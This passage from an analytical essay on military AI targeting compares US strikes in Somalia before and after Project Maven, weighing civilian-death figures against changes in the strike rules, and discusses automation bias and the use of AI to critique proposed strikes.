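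### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia before and after the military introduced Maven there. The journalist Katrina Manson had reported that this happened at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged American strikes and reported civilian harm to compare the two years on either side. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny, and the last row is the deaths divided by the strikes.

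| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The number of deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from the higher rate per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 14% to over 20%, but the first period had only 64 strikes, so a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

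A comparison like this can't show that Maven caused the rise, because other things changed too, mainly the rules for strikes. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who led American special operations in Africa at the time of the change, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for who could be a target "changed dramatically". *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that the Pentagon let lower levels of command authorise strikes.

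The new rules came nine months before Maven, so part of their effect falls in the earlier period and part in the later one. Monthly figures would help a little. If the number of strikes jumped in the spring of 2017, Maven can't have been the cause. A rise that began the following winter would fit Maven better, although commanders may also have taken months to use their new freedom.

Maven could also have contributed to the deaths without making any strike less careful. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and more strikes at the same rate of error kill more civilians. Or it might have had no effect, because the first versions were often poor. According to Manson, they detected fewer than 30% of objects correctly in unfamiliar terrain, and at times fewer than 10%. She gives no figure for Somalia, but the software may have done better there because the developers had trained it on thousands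 of hours of drone video from the country.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, in the same area and against the same kind of target. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used Maven. According to Hehir, when asked about reported AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI.

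Shabibi's conclusion is more limited than the headline figures suggest. He finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which contradicts claims that it did. But his data can't rule out that it did, because looser rules might have led to even more deaths without Maven. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but testing that claim would require the same undisclosed records.

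### How to spend the time that a machine saves

The first argument for these systems is speed. A commander who takes an hour to confirm that a launcher is hostile may lose the target or the soldiers it is aimed at. War on the Rocks adds that Western armies that refuse the technology would be at a disadvantage against armies that adopt it.

Software that speeds up information gathering can leave people more time for judgement. Suppose a team spends 50 minutes gathering information about a target and 10 minutes judging it. If software cuts the gathering to 5 minutes, the team could spend 55 minutes on judgement and still finish one case an hour, or keep the 10-minute review and finish four. Kurilla's account suggests that the American military has mainly used the technology to attack more targets, though he also said that more people were needed to review them.

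Software can also be used to challenge a proposed strike. War on the Rocks recommends using AI as a red team, a group whose job is to find fault with a plan. It would test each proposal against legal and strategic criteria, look for similar past cases, and warn of consequences the planners had missed. Ramos wanted something like this, and in Uruzgan such a system could have shown the screeners' messages directly to the ground commander.

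Automation bias might even help when a machine reports that a child is present instead of proposing an attack. People may defer too readily to that report as well, but their mistake would then usually be to hold fire, which can endanger soldiers but spares people the law presumes to be civilians.

The risk is that reviewers treat the absence of a warning from a detector as proof that no civilians are present. Suppose civilians are present at 200 of 1,000 proposed strikes, and reviewers working alone miss them at 100 of these. A detector that finds civilians at 80% of the 200 misses 40. If the reviewers keep looking as carefully as before, and their mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, they catch half of those 40 and miss only 20. If they stop looking, they miss all 40, which is still fewer than the 100 they miss alone. But if the detector finds civilians at only 40% of the 200 and the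 reviewers stop looking, they miss 120, more than they would without it.

Testers can measure how many civilians a detector finds, at least where the civilians are children or others who are visibly not fighters. The detector would not help with an adult villager who carries a rifle, because the reviewer would still need other evidence about him and the authority to wait for it. War on the Rocks acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. A commander who wants human judgement on such cases therefore has to accept fewer strikes per day than the software could support.
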